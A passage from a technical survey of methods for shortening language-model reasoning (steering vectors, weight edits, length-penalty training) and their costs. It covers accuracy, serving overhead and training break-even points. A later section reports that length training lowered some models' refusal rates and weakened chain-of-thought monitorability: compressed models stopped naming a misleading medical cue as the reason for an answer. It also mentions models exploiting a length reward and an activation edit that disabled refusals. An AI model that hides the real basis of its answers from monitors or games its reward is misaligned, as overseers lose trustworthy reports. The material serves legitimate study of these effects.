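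*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) tests more directly whether steering preserves useful checks. Of 100 GSM8K questions that an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model had solved through explicit self-checking, the model still answered 97 correctly when steered. However, the method is meant to make answers more reliable, not to shorten reasoning, and GSM8K is also where VERS did the least damage.

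### A lighter penalty on hard problems

Reinforcement learning can apply different pressure to different questions, as GRPO-λ and DDCA do. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, tested a simple version on a 15-billion-parameter model, which they trained on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calling. Their ordinary penalty is zero up to 14,000 tokens and rises to 1 at the limit of 16,000. For a response of length L in that range, it is

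penalty = (L − 14,000) / 2,000

The difficulty-aware version multiplies the penalty on a correct response by s, the share of the eight rollouts for that question that were correct. Wrong responses and those that reach the limit unfinished still get the full penalty. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens loses 0.5 under the ordinary rule. Under the difficulty-aware rule, it loses 0.06 if it is the only correct answer of the eight, and 0.44 if seven are correct.

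| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |
| GPQA | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

The model trained with the difficulty-aware penalty was more accurate on all four benchmarks than the one trained with the ordinary penalty, and it used 2% to 28% more tokens. To see where the difference came from, Pardinas and colleagues sorted the 30 AIME problems by how often the model with the ordinary penalty had solved them. In each cell, the result for the ordinary penalty comes first.

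| Solve rate | Problems | Accuracy | Tokens when correct | Tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 6 | 10% → 22% | 21,766 → 23,259 | 22,810 → 27,590 |
| 25% to 50% | 1 | 30% → 80% | 5,499 → 6,310 | 5,355 → 7,148 |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60% → 88% | 15,192 → 12,320 | 18,915 → 23,401 |
| 75% and above | 19 | 96% → 94% | 6,170 → 5,818 | 14,608 → 11,958 |

Reasoning was longer on the hardest problems and correct answers were shorter on the easier ones, which is the intended pattern. The evidence is weak, though, because the five problems in the middle groups account for about 5.4 of the 6.6 points gained overall. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the pattern, since one model's scores determined the groups.

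The new rule's direct effect is to allow longer correct answers to hard questions. The shorter answers on easy problems can't be a direct effect, because the new rule never penalizes a response more than the ordinary rule does. Neither rule applies below 14,000 tokens, and correct answers in the easiest group averaged about 6,000.

Pardinas and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 divide AIME responses into steps and classify each one. Compared with the original model, the share of non-productive steps fell from 21.4% to 14.2%, while verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% and backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%. The number of steps hardly changed, but steps in correct responses were about 35% shorter.

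The classifier was instructed to count any step that repeated an earlier conclusion as non-productive, even if it looked like verification. The figures therefore suggest fewer repeated checks and more new ones, which VERS did not achieve. But the comparison is with the model before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the difficulty-aware rule in particular caused the change. A verification label also doesn't show that the check corrected anything.

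### Difficulty is an imperfect guide

A rule like this assumes that harder questions benefit from longer reasoning. In the training experiment described earlier, He and colleagues found that length mattered mainly on questions the model solved only some of the time. They saw the same pattern in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters that had not gone through this training. For this test, they sampled 64 responses to each question from GSM8K and MATH-500 and compared each response's length with the average length of correct responses to the same question.

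On questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of correct responses, and fell for responses that were much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, but it casts doubt on allowing the most tokens for the hardest questions. Extra tokens are wasted if a model can't solve the problem at all, so a low solve rate alone doesn't show that more reasoning would help.

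Simple length rewards can also stop working partway through training. He et al. subtracted the response's length divided by the 6,144-token limit from the reward, so a correct answer at the limit got zero reward, the same as an empty response.

With this reward, Qwen3-4B's responses first got shorter without losing accuracy. Later their average length rose again, because wrong answers remained much longer while correct ones kept shrinking, and fewer responses contained a readable final answer. He et al. suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's responses collapsed in length after about 35 steps and its accuracy fell, while the larger Qwen3-8B stayed accurate and its response length rebounded only slightly, late in training.

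Their alternative, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), sorts the 16 rollouts for a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. If the shorter half is more accurate, CARE subtracts L/6,144 from every rollout's reward. If the longer half is more accurate, it adds that amount, and if the halves tie, it applies no length term. The halves tie when all 16 rollouts are correct, so GRPO can't magnify trivial length differences. But training then doesn't directly push the model to be brief on the questions where overthinking is most obvious.

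| Model | Original | GRPO on correctness alone | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

These figures are averages over MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems. When averaged over three evaluations with different random seeds, CARE's accuracy advantage over GRPO is 1.7, 0.7 and 0.6 points, smaller than the 2.6, 2.6 and 1.0 points shown here. The accuracy gain is modest, but the saving of 8% to 11% over GRPO is useful.

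CARE's signal is also noisy. He and colleagues recomputed the preference from eight of the 16 rollouts, and in cases where the full group had a preference, the two matched only about three quarters of the time. CARE counts chains cut off at the token limit as wrong, so it may favour shorter reasoning on a question where the longer chains only needed more tokens to finish.

### How selective training is

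A reward can draw on information that a fixed vector lacks. *Know When to Stop* uses the known answer to divide a chain into segments, and gives full credit to the one that first reaches it. If k segments in a row have already confirmed the answer, the next gets credit

d = max(γᵏ, γ_min)

With γ at 0.5, for instance, successive confirmations receive rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, down to a floor. This rewards the first correct result more than its repetitions, which VERS could not do. Segments where the model drifts away from the answer receive a penalty that grows with each token.

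*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) uses a cruder reward, which counts reflection by trigger words and scales the penalty to the complexity of the problem. Within one response, a "wait" that uncovers a mistake counts the same as one that doesn't, so the method is closer to a word ban whose strength varies with the problem.

Some papers report that training preserves reflection, but their measures are inconclusive. *Long Chain-of-Thought Compression via Fine-Grained Group Policy Optimization* (2026) counts words such as "wait" and "hmm" per hundred tokens and finds that most remain. But if a response shrinks from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens and the rate stays at one per hundred, the number of these words falls from 40 to 20. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) finds that the shortest responses on easy problems shrank sharply while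 the longest ones on hard problems stayed near the token limit. The shortening looks selective, but responses near the limit may be unfinished.

Shortening can also become less selective under a constant length penalty. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness during training with two length penalties. Shorter responses were more often correct at first, but this correlation weakened as training continued. Stronger penalties also lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

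A model trained on steered responses can even inherit the accuracy losses from steering. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct responses it had written under VERS. Without steering at run time, the new model used 33.2% fewer tokens on a mixed set of MATH problems and lost 0.85 points of accuracy. On AIME and AMC problems, it used 15.7% fewer tokens and lost 4.46 points, so training only on correct responses had not taught it when to keep checking.

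Reinforcement learning does better than activation edits on competition problems, but we can't tell from the scores whether it keeps the right checks, because a trained model that makes fewer mistakes can lose some useful checks and still score higher. On AIME 2025, CARE raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 45.7% to 53.9% with 30% fewer tokens, whereas VERS lowered the same model's accuracy on competition problems. However, GRPO without a length term reached 55.4%, and the 16,384-token test limit probably cut off many of the original model's responses.

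There is fairly good evidence that training is selective between questions. The change in Apriel-Reasoner's step types suggests that training may also be selective between individual checks within a chain, but no one has shown that the checks it kept are the ones that repair mistakes. A researcher could test this by applying Vitenko's forced answers to a model trained with a length penalty and to a steered copy of the original model at the same average length, then comparing how many useful checks each retains.

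## What each method costs to build and run

A steering vector usually takes little compute to build but adds a little computation to every token. Training takes much more compute at the start and adds none afterwards. Weight edits take little compute to build and add none at run time, but they fix the length in advance.

### Building a vector or an edit

Activation-Steered Compression needs very little data. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used 50 questions, each with a verbose chain written by the reasoning model and a concise one written by GPT-4o. They ran the model over these 100 texts and recorded its state at the last token of each. To set the steering strength, they computed two derivatives at each of 50 states, which takes a few seconds. An operator still has to test the calibrated strength, because Sun and colleagues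 found that it hardly changed Qwen3-4B's reasoning length.

One vector may work for several kinds of question. On MATH-500, R1-Distill 7B scored 89.0% with 1,543 tokens using a vector built from that benchmark, and 88.8% with 1,631 tokens using one built from GSM8K. In a later version under the same title, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use 100 pairs and learn the vector by optimization, which adds a small training run but keeps the model's weights frozen.

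Other methods need far more text. Manifold Steering sampled 100,000 responses and discarded most of them. If the responses averaged 4,000 tokens, they totaled 400 million tokens, which would take 80 GPU-hours to generate at an assumed 5 million tokens per GPU-hour. At the same rate, generating the 50 verbose chains for Activation-Steered Compression would take less than three minutes. VERS additionally requires a trained pair of explanation models.

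Searching for the best layer and strength can also take more compute than making the vector. If an operator tries five strengths at each of ten layers on 500 problems, and responses average 3,000 tokens, the search generates 75 million tokens, which takes 15 GPU-hours at the assumed rate. Each new model needs its own search. Steer2Edit's coarse search covers 125 combinations of settings, but Sun and colleagues report that the whole search takes only minutes per model. Each edit is a single calculation, so most of that time is presumably spent generating test answers.

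### Running a steered model

Adding a vector takes a few thousand additions per layer, which is trivial for a model with billions of weights. The larger slowdown comes from how steering code interacts with serving software. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and launching each one separately causes delays. *CoRun* (2026) explains that serving software avoids most of these delays with CUDA graphs, which record the series once and replay it with a single launch. A replay needs the same operations and memory addresses every time, so steering code that interrupts the model between layers can force the operator to turn the graphs off.

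In tests reported in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), CUDA graphs made Qwen2.5-7B 1.26 times as fast on an H100 GPU handling one request at a time. A steered model running without them would need to write 20.6% fewer tokens to finish as quickly as an unsteered model with them. Lin and colleagues' vector at strength 4 saved 18% of R1-Distill 7B's tokens on MATH-500, so steering a similar model without CUDA graphs could make it slightly slower. On an L4, a slower GPU, the graphs made no difference.

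Activation edits are also harder to run on shared servers. These servers use continuous batching, which regroups requests at every step and processes tokens from many users together, so the server must apply a vector meant for one user only to that user's tokens.

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering into vLLM, a widely used serving program. They measured the overhead of steering on R1-Distill 1.5B with vectors of zeros, which leave the output length unchanged. The table gives tokens per second for responses of up to 2,048 tokens on an A6000 GPU, with the loss of speed in brackets.

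| Steering | One request at a time | Many requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 7,562 |
| One layer | 58.6 (13.6%) | 7,244 (4.2%) |
| All 28 layers | 56.8 (16.2%) | 7,074 (6.5%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 52.3 (23.0%) | 6,854 (9.4%) |

For a single request, steering one layer adds nearly as much overhead as steering all 28, so most of the overhead seems to be fixed, and it can be spread across many requests. If the 6.5% slowdown also applied to Manifold Steering, its 41% token saving on MATH-500 would still cut generation time by about 37%.

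Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 and 22.3 times as fast as two older steering tools. Those tools run on the Transformers library, which lacks many of vLLM's optimizations, and these optimizations probably account for much of the difference.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compiles the steering into the CUDA graph. This is harder for methods such as SEAL, which act only at certain tokens. OrigaMI runs both the test for those tokens and the steering step on the GPU every time, and the test result determines whether the vector is added, so the recorded series of kernels never changes. The server can also switch a vector on or off for each request.

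Blum and colleagues report negligible overhead. They add that EasySteer's fast mode supports only some steering methods and that the others run much more slowly. Each group tested its own software, but both sets of results suggest that a simple steering vector need not slow a busy server much.

### Why weight edits have no run-time overhead

A weight edit changes the numbers in a matrix but not its shape. In Steer2Edit, for example, the operator computes (I + cv̂v̂ᵀ)W once and stores the result in place of W. The model then performs the same multiplications as before, and CUDA graphs work normally. The edited model takes as long per token as the original, so no overhead offsets the time saved by generating fewer tokens.

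An operator who wants several reasoning lengths needs extra storage, but storing only the edits would take much less space than storing full copies of the model. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, while steering vectors for all 28 of its layers take about 0.2 MB in total.

Adding the same steering vector at every token is equivalent to adding a bias, a fixed set of numbers, to a layer's output. If the model's architecture allows a bias there, the operator can store the vector with the weights. This does not work for methods that change the steering strength during a response.

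### What training costs

Training also leaves the forward pass unchanged, so almost all of its added compute is spent before the model is used. Step counts are a poor measure of that compute because batch sizes and response limits differ, so L1's 820 steps could take more or less compute than 820 steps of another method.

Zhao and colleagues claim that, compared with reinforcement learning, on-policy SFT halves memory use and step time and speeds up convergence by 70%. They measured this against only one baseline, ThinkPrune, which combines GRPO with a length cap. They trained the 1.5B model with both methods on a single H100 with 94 GB of memory.

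The 70% already includes the shorter steps. On-policy SFT's response length settled after about 300 steps, compared with 500 for ThinkPrune. That is 60% as many steps, each taking about half as long:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The run therefore took about 30% of the time. Zhao and colleagues say each step is faster because on-policy SFT doesn't keep a reference model in memory for the KL term and updates the weights only on correct rollouts within the cap. Any GRPO method that drops the KL term also avoids keeping the reference model in memory, so on-policy SFT's advantage over such methods is probably smaller.

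The training settings allow a rough estimate of the total compute, which these ratios don't give. If each step used 64 questions with eight rollouts each, 300 steps would produce 153,600 responses. With a cap of 3,500 tokens per response, that is at most 538 million tokens, or 108 GPU-hours at the assumed rate, plus the time for updates. Generating the responses for Manifold Steering could take nearly as many GPU-hours, so building a steering method doesn't always take much less compute than a short training run on a small model.

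The cap also affects how much compute is needed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a cap of 3,000 tokens used the least compute but slightly lowered accuracy, while 4,000 used the most. They chose 3,500 because it matched the accuracy of the 4,000-token cap with a moderate amount of compute.

### When training pays for itself

Training is worth its cost in computation once it has saved as many tokens as the same GPUs could have generated during training:

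queries needed = training cost in tokens / extra tokens saved per query

Suppose that training takes 1,000 GPU-hours, a GPU generates 5 million tokens per hour, and the trained model saves 2,000 more tokens per query than the cheaper alternative. All three figures are assumptions. The result is

(1,000 × 5,000,000) / 2,000 = 2,500,000 queries

A service with 100,000 queries a day would reach this in 25 days. One with 1,000 a day would need almost seven years, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

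"Extra" here means beyond the tokens steering would already have saved. The next table compares the savings from on-policy SFT with those from Manifold Steering, using the original 7B model's token counts from Zhao and colleagues. It still assumes that training uses 5 billion tokens, and it ignores the resources steering uses. The results are approximate because the savings come from separate papers.

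| Type of question | Original tokens | Extra tokens saved by training | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,701 | 150 | 33 million |
| MATH-500 | 4,132 | 1,260 | 4.0 million |
| AIME 2024 | 13,960 | 6,300 | 790,000 |

Training recovers the compute it uses about 40 times sooner on AIME problems than on school word problems, where steering already saves most of what training would.

The break-even point depends just as much on the number of tokens generated per GPU-hour. The busy server in Xu and colleagues' tests generated about 27 million tokens per hour without steering, which would raise the original estimate from 2.5 million queries to 13.6 million. The H100 that handled one request at a time generated only about 300,000 per hour, which would lower it to about 150,000. These tests used different models and GPUs, but they show why a lightly used server makes up for the GPU time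 spent on training after fewer queries: each token it avoids generating saves more GPU time.

The formula counts only tokens. Training may be worthwhile much earlier if it also makes the model more accurate, but if it damages other abilities, it may never be worthwhile, however many tokens it saves.

### Why time and price don't fall in proportion

Steering can reduce running time by a larger factor than it reduces the number of tokens. Azizi and colleagues found that it made an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model 2.73 times as fast on MATH-500 when run on an A6000 GPU. The model's average reasoning chain fell from 3,554 to 2,353 tokens, which would make it only 1.51 times as fast if every token took the same time.

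Later tokens take longer to generate because attention has to process more earlier text. But even if attention took all the time, so that time grew with the square of length, a response of average length would be only 1.51² = 2.28 times as fast, not 2.73. A few very long responses could account for the rest, because they have a large effect on the average of squared lengths and because every request in a fixed batch waits for the longest one. The timing and token counts may also come from different test conditions, so an operator shouldn't expect a one-third cut in tokens to make responses 2.73 times as fast.

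Azizi and colleagues also state, without describing the test, that halving a sequence from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens cuts latency by about 40% on an A100 GPU. A reduction of less than half is plausible when part of the response time is fixed. Suppose a request spends 2 seconds waiting and processing the prompt, then generates 100 tokens per second. Cutting the response from 400 tokens to 200 reduces the total time from 6 seconds to 4, or by 33%. Halving a 4,000-token response reduces the total by 48%, because the fixed delay is a smaller share of it.

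On a shared server, finishing one response early may not speed up the others. *CoRun* gives the example of software that has 31 tokens to process, one from each request, and a recorded graph for 32, so it adds an empty token and runs the 32-token graph. The operator benefits when another request takes the free place, or when traffic falls enough to need fewer GPUs. Shorter reasoning chains also use less memory for earlier tokens, which leaves room for more requests.

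Shortening the reasoning lowers only part of a request's price, since providers usually charge for the prompt and the final answer too. A request with 10,000 prompt tokens at $2 per million, and 2,000 reasoning tokens and 500 answer tokens at $10 per million, costs 4.5 cents. Halving the reasoning saves 1 cent, or 22%. An agent that rereads a long history at every turn would save a smaller share.

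### Who can use each method

The access needed to build a method can differ from the access needed to use it.

| Method | Needed to build it | Needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Model weights and example chains | Serving software that can change activations |
| Weight edit | Model weights and example chains | The edited model |
| Length penalty | Model weights, training GPUs and questions with checkable answers | The trained model |
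| Trained budget | The same as for a length penalty | The trained model and a prompt or API setting |

Only the provider of a closed model can apply Azizi and colleagues' method to it, though they describe the method as equally suitable for open and closed models. Software such as OrigaMI would let a provider offer steering as a per-request setting, but the provider would have to choose safe strengths and test them.

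Weight edits are easier to share. If the licence allows it, one person can edit an open model's weights and publish the result for others to run in ordinary software. A model trained with a length penalty can be shared the same way.

A trained budget or effort setting, like DeepSeek's, suits a commercial API best because the provider pays for training once and every customer can use the setting. If a provider offers no such setting, its customers can still ask for concise reasoning in the prompt, which costs nothing to build.

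## Robustness on other tasks, safety behaviour and readable reasoning

Researchers develop most length controls on mathematics problems. When a provider deploys a model with such a control for general use, the control also changes how the model writes code, answers medical questions and responds to harmful requests. Mathematics scores give little information about those changes.

### Code and science questions

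Huang and colleagues derived their Manifold Steering directions from mathematics and applied them to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond. Across four R1-Distill models, token use fell by 12% to 27%, and they report that accuracy held. The saving was similar on AMC and AIME problems but much larger on GSM8K. This may be because harder questions need more reasoning, rather than because the direction transfers badly. Testing a second direction built from programming answers would help show which explanation is right.

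Other activation and weight edits have transferred less well. On graduate-level science questions, Sheng and colleagues' vector lost accuracy, and Steer2Edit appeared to.

Li and colleagues trained models with AALC on the MATH dataset and tested them on three sets of competition problems and on GPQA. The table gives accuracy and mean tokens for R1-Distill 7B. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

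| Benchmark | Original | Trained on correctness alone | AALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7%, 3,218 | 26.7%, 3,039 | 30.0%, 2,724 |
| AMC 2024 | 26.1%, 3,142 | 47.8%, 1,598 | 52.2%, 1,265 |
| CNMO 2024 | 16.7%, 3,109 | 61.1%, 2,887 | 66.6%, 2,730 |
| GPQA | 13.1%, 3,054 | 32.3%, 3,003 | 37.9%, 2,749 |

The original model's scores are misleading because the length limit cut off most of its answers, and its 13.1% on GPQA is worse than guessing. AALC was more accurate than training on correctness alone on all four sets, but by only one problem on AIME.

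AALC's shorter answers carried over to other tasks less well than its accuracy did. Its answers were 51% shorter than the correctness-only model's on MATH, but only 8% shorter on GPQA and 5% to 21% shorter on the competition problems. The length limit may hide some of the reduction, since answers that would have run to 5,000 and 8,000 tokens are counted as the same length if both reach the limit.

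The other model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did not improve on GPQA with AALC. It scored 30.1% originally, 32.3% after training on correctness alone and 30.0% with AALC. This contradicts the paper's statement that AALC models did better on every dataset.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models on competition mathematics problems with three kinds of length pressure, and every method also shortened the reasoning on a general-knowledge test. Precise control of length is harder to transfer, as L1's 40% length error on MMLU showed. Apriel-Reasoner's gains on LiveCodeBench are weak evidence of transfer because its training included programming.

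There is less evidence on agents that use tools. DeepSeek tested its effort levels on tool-use tasks, but I found no similar tests of steering vectors or of models trained on mathematics with a length penalty.

### Refusing harmful requests

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, gave original and shortened models the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and used a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each response as safe or unsafe. They also tested whether the models would acknowledge when a question could not be answered from the accompanying text. The table gives results before and after L1-Exact training, with mean tokens in brackets.

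| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 21.5% (655) → 20.3% (643) | 51.0% (1,125) → 34.6% (395) |
| R1-Distill 7B | 30.5% (738) → 29.0% (633) | 60.2% (373) → 56.4% (362) |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% (682) → 58.8% (553) | 75.8% (523) → 79.0% (373) |

Qwen3-8B gave 40 more unsafe responses out of 400, but got slightly better at recognizing unanswerable questions. DeepScaleR got worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, while its safety score stayed about the same. L1-Max gave similar results. The stable safety scores of these two smaller models are not very reassuring, because both already gave unsafe responses to most of the requests, and DeepScaleR's responses to those requests hardly got shorter.

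The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 90% of 513 sampled responses, so judging errors probably don't explain the loss in Qwen3-8B. On AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks for agents with tools, the same model's completion rate rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. That rate can rise because a model refuses less often or because it gets better at using tools.

It isn't clear that shorter reasoning caused the loss of safety. Zeng and colleagues had no comparison model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the length term, and they cite earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals. In another of their tests, adding "Be concise." to Qwen3-8B's instructions lowered its share of safe responses to 63.0%, even though its responses to harmful requests got 29% longer.

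Zeng and colleagues conjecture that training overwrites weights that support refusals, or that a shorter chain of thought leaves the model less room to notice that a request is harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) makes the second idea plausible. It reports that a model's choice between refusing and complying varies much less when its chain of thought is held fixed, so what the model writes there affects the choice.

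In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to infer a harmful aim from information scattered through a long text. Higher reasoning effort raised the share of safe responses at every text length, with diminishing gains. At low effort, most unsafe responses came from models that had worked out the aim but not recognized it as harmful. The study varied an effort setting, not a steering vector or length penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about those methods.

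Training for brevity doesn't have to reduce safety. Zeng and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. They chose pairs in which the better answer was also shorter. Qwen3-8B trained this way wrote 19.3% fewer reasoning tokens on GSM8K and MATH-500 with about the same accuracy, and its share of safe responses fell by 3.8 points instead of 10. But its responses to harmful requests were only 5% shorter, so the smaller loss of safety may be partly due to weaker compression. On another 8B model, DPO raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2% while cutting their length by 73%.

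A combined score can hide such losses. Zeng and colleagues define

E = (new score / original score)² × √(original length / new length)

where a value above 1 counts as a net benefit. O1-Pruner, a length-training method, cut QwQ-32B-Preview's safe responses from 64.2% to 54.2% and their length from 1,718 to 847 tokens. This gives 0.71 × 1.42, or about 1.02, so a 10-point loss of safety counts as an improvement. Length and safety need separate reporting.

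No study found for this report measures how length-steering vectors affect refusals. Huang and colleagues applied their projection method to a direction associated with refusal, and it stopped a conventional model from refusing harmful requests. This shows that activation edits can disable refusals when designed to, but not that a vector meant to shorten reasoning would also do so.

### Predicting the model's answers from its chain

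A chain of thought can also help people oversee a model, if it describes what the answer depends on. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether length training makes it less useful for oversight. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, each with a fixed cap (ThinkPrune), with a reward for being shorter than other rollouts (GLP), and with L1 at budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. That gives 15 combinations of model and setting.

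To measure faithfulness, they showed a predictor model one question and the tested model's answer, then asked it to guess the answer to a similar question. For example, the two questions might describe patients who differ only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The predictor guessed once without the chain from the original question and once with it. If its accuracy was a_no without the chain and a_cot with it, the score is

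gain = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For instance, a rise from 60% to 72% gives 0.12 / 0.40 = 30%. The original models scored between 29.8% and 38.4% over seven datasets, most of them about medical or financial predictions.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's chains by about 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, and ThinkPrune left the score intact on two models while shortening their chains by 29% and 42%.

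Most of the damage came from less consistent answers. If a model gives answer A only 60% of the time, no explanation can let a predictor be right more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and found that changes in the faithfulness score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

On a diabetes dataset, for example, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training, with a 1,000-token budget, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group and a quarter for those with normal glucose. In its chains of thought, the model still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably matched the patient's glucose level.

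The chains themselves also became less informative on questions where the small change in the input altered the model's answer. On those questions, the predictor's accuracy with the chain fell by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations. The study compares trained models with the originals, so it can't show how much of either effect comes from length pressure and how much from further training on mathematics.

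### Reasons that disappear from the chain

A monitor reads the reasoning chain to detect a particular influence on the answer, which is a narrower task than a predictor's. Lewis-Lim and colleagues inserted such influences themselves, so they knew when one had changed the model's answer. They scored the monitor on how well it caught influenced answers without flagging others.

In one test, the model helped a user with a decision after seeing clues about the user's views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning chains up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains still began by summarizing the user's profile and linking the answer to it.

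Misleading medical cues were harder to detect. The test used 150 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying that most colleagues or most doctors favoured a particular wrong option. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a 512-token budget lowered scores by more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-4B's score, for instance, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The models stopped presenting the cue as the reason for their answer in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor judged that its chain had ignored it in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue as if it merely confirmed a clinical argument, in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. The cue was still visible to the monitor in those responses, but nothing in the chain indicated that it had determined the answer.

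These losses depended more on how much training had shortened the chain than on its final length. Olmo3-7B at the 512-token budget wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen's 0.83. Therefore, no single minimum number of tokens is safe for every model.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier studies with mixed results. MacDermott and colleagues found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitoring, although some models learned to exploit the reward while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. I found no similar test of a steered model. Because a steering vector can suppress expressions of doubt, it might also hide uncertainty that would be useful for monitoring, though this is conjecture.

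### Chains that people can follow

A reasoning chain may contain enough information for a monitor and still be hard for a person to follow. In tests of AALC, human judges preferred answers from the shortened R1-Distill 7B to those from the correctness-only model in 57.8% of comparisons on GSM8K and 61.6% on MATH, counting a tie as half a win. These comparisons don't test readability, because a correct answer automatically beat a wrong one, and the instructions written for GPT-4o, the automatic judge, listed conciseness as a merit.

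Li and colleagues' own examples, however, suggest that shorter reasoning can be harder to follow. At step 30 of training, a model asked for the sum of the first ten positive even numbers described the sequence, defined its variables and stated the formula. By step 60, its response had shrunk to little more than 10/2 × (2 + 20) = 110. Someone who knows the formula can check that line at once, but a student may not know where it came from. Li and colleagues conclude that the efficiency gains came with a loss of interpretability, but they rely on selected examples and did not measure how well readers understood the answers.

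Steering can make text unreadable more directly. At high strength, VERS made one model switch to Chinese and another get stuck in loops. Moderate steering may leave text readable, but testing that would require a reader study.

### Inputs designed to prolong reasoning

Some inputs are designed to make a model generate far more text than a request needs, which raises the provider's costs and slows the service for everyone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey this problem in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* and divide the resulting behaviour into overthinking and unbounded drift. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and can still stop normally. In unbounded drift, it loses track of the task or can no longer stop normally, and it often repeats itself.

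The survey covers trained length control and control vectors that regulate the depth of reasoning. It classes them as efficiency measures, which may indirectly reduce the computation a hostile input causes but were not designed to resist such inputs. Zhang and colleagues also say that dedicated defences against endless reasoning remain scarce.

A length penalty teaches a model to write less on ordinary training questions, but it does not limit how long the model's response can be when an input is chosen to defeat the penalty. A fixed vector does not limit this either, and one that is too strong can cause loops. A hard token limit enforced by the software does cap each response, but not the number of turns an agent takes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend treating the budget as a security limit that also covers tool use and work spread over many turns.

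### Where each approach has been tested

The table collects the measured results. A dash means that no measurement has turned up.

| Kind of shift | Steering | Length training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Manifold Steering saved 12% to 27% with accuracy reported as stable | Apriel-Reasoner halved tokens and gained accuracy, after training on programming |
| Graduate-level science | Manifold Steering saved 12% to 27% with accuracy reported as stable; Sheng and colleagues' vector lost accuracy | AALC gained 5.6 points over correctness-only training on one model and lost 2.3 on another |
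| Ordinary tasks for agents with tools | – | DeepSeek's effort levels changed length reliably, with uneven effects on accuracy |
| Harmful requests | – | L1 cut Qwen3-8B's safe responses by 10 points; little change in two smaller models |
| Unanswerable questions | – | L1 lost 16 points on DeepScaleR and gained 3 on Qwen3-8B |
| Predicting answers from the chain | – | Worse in 11 of 15 combinations, mostly because answers were less consistent |
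| Detecting outside influence | – | Mostly intact, but worse for medical cues under heavy compression |
| Readability for people | VERS sometimes changed language or looped at high strength | AALC dropped explanations in selected examples |
| Inputs designed to prolong reasoning | – | – |

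## Methods that combine steering vectors with training

Reinforcement learning can adjust a steering vector along with the model's weights, or a vector can steer the responses that the model learns from. Researchers have also trained vectors on frozen models to see how much of reinforcement learning's effect such a small change can reproduce.

### Training a vector and the weights together

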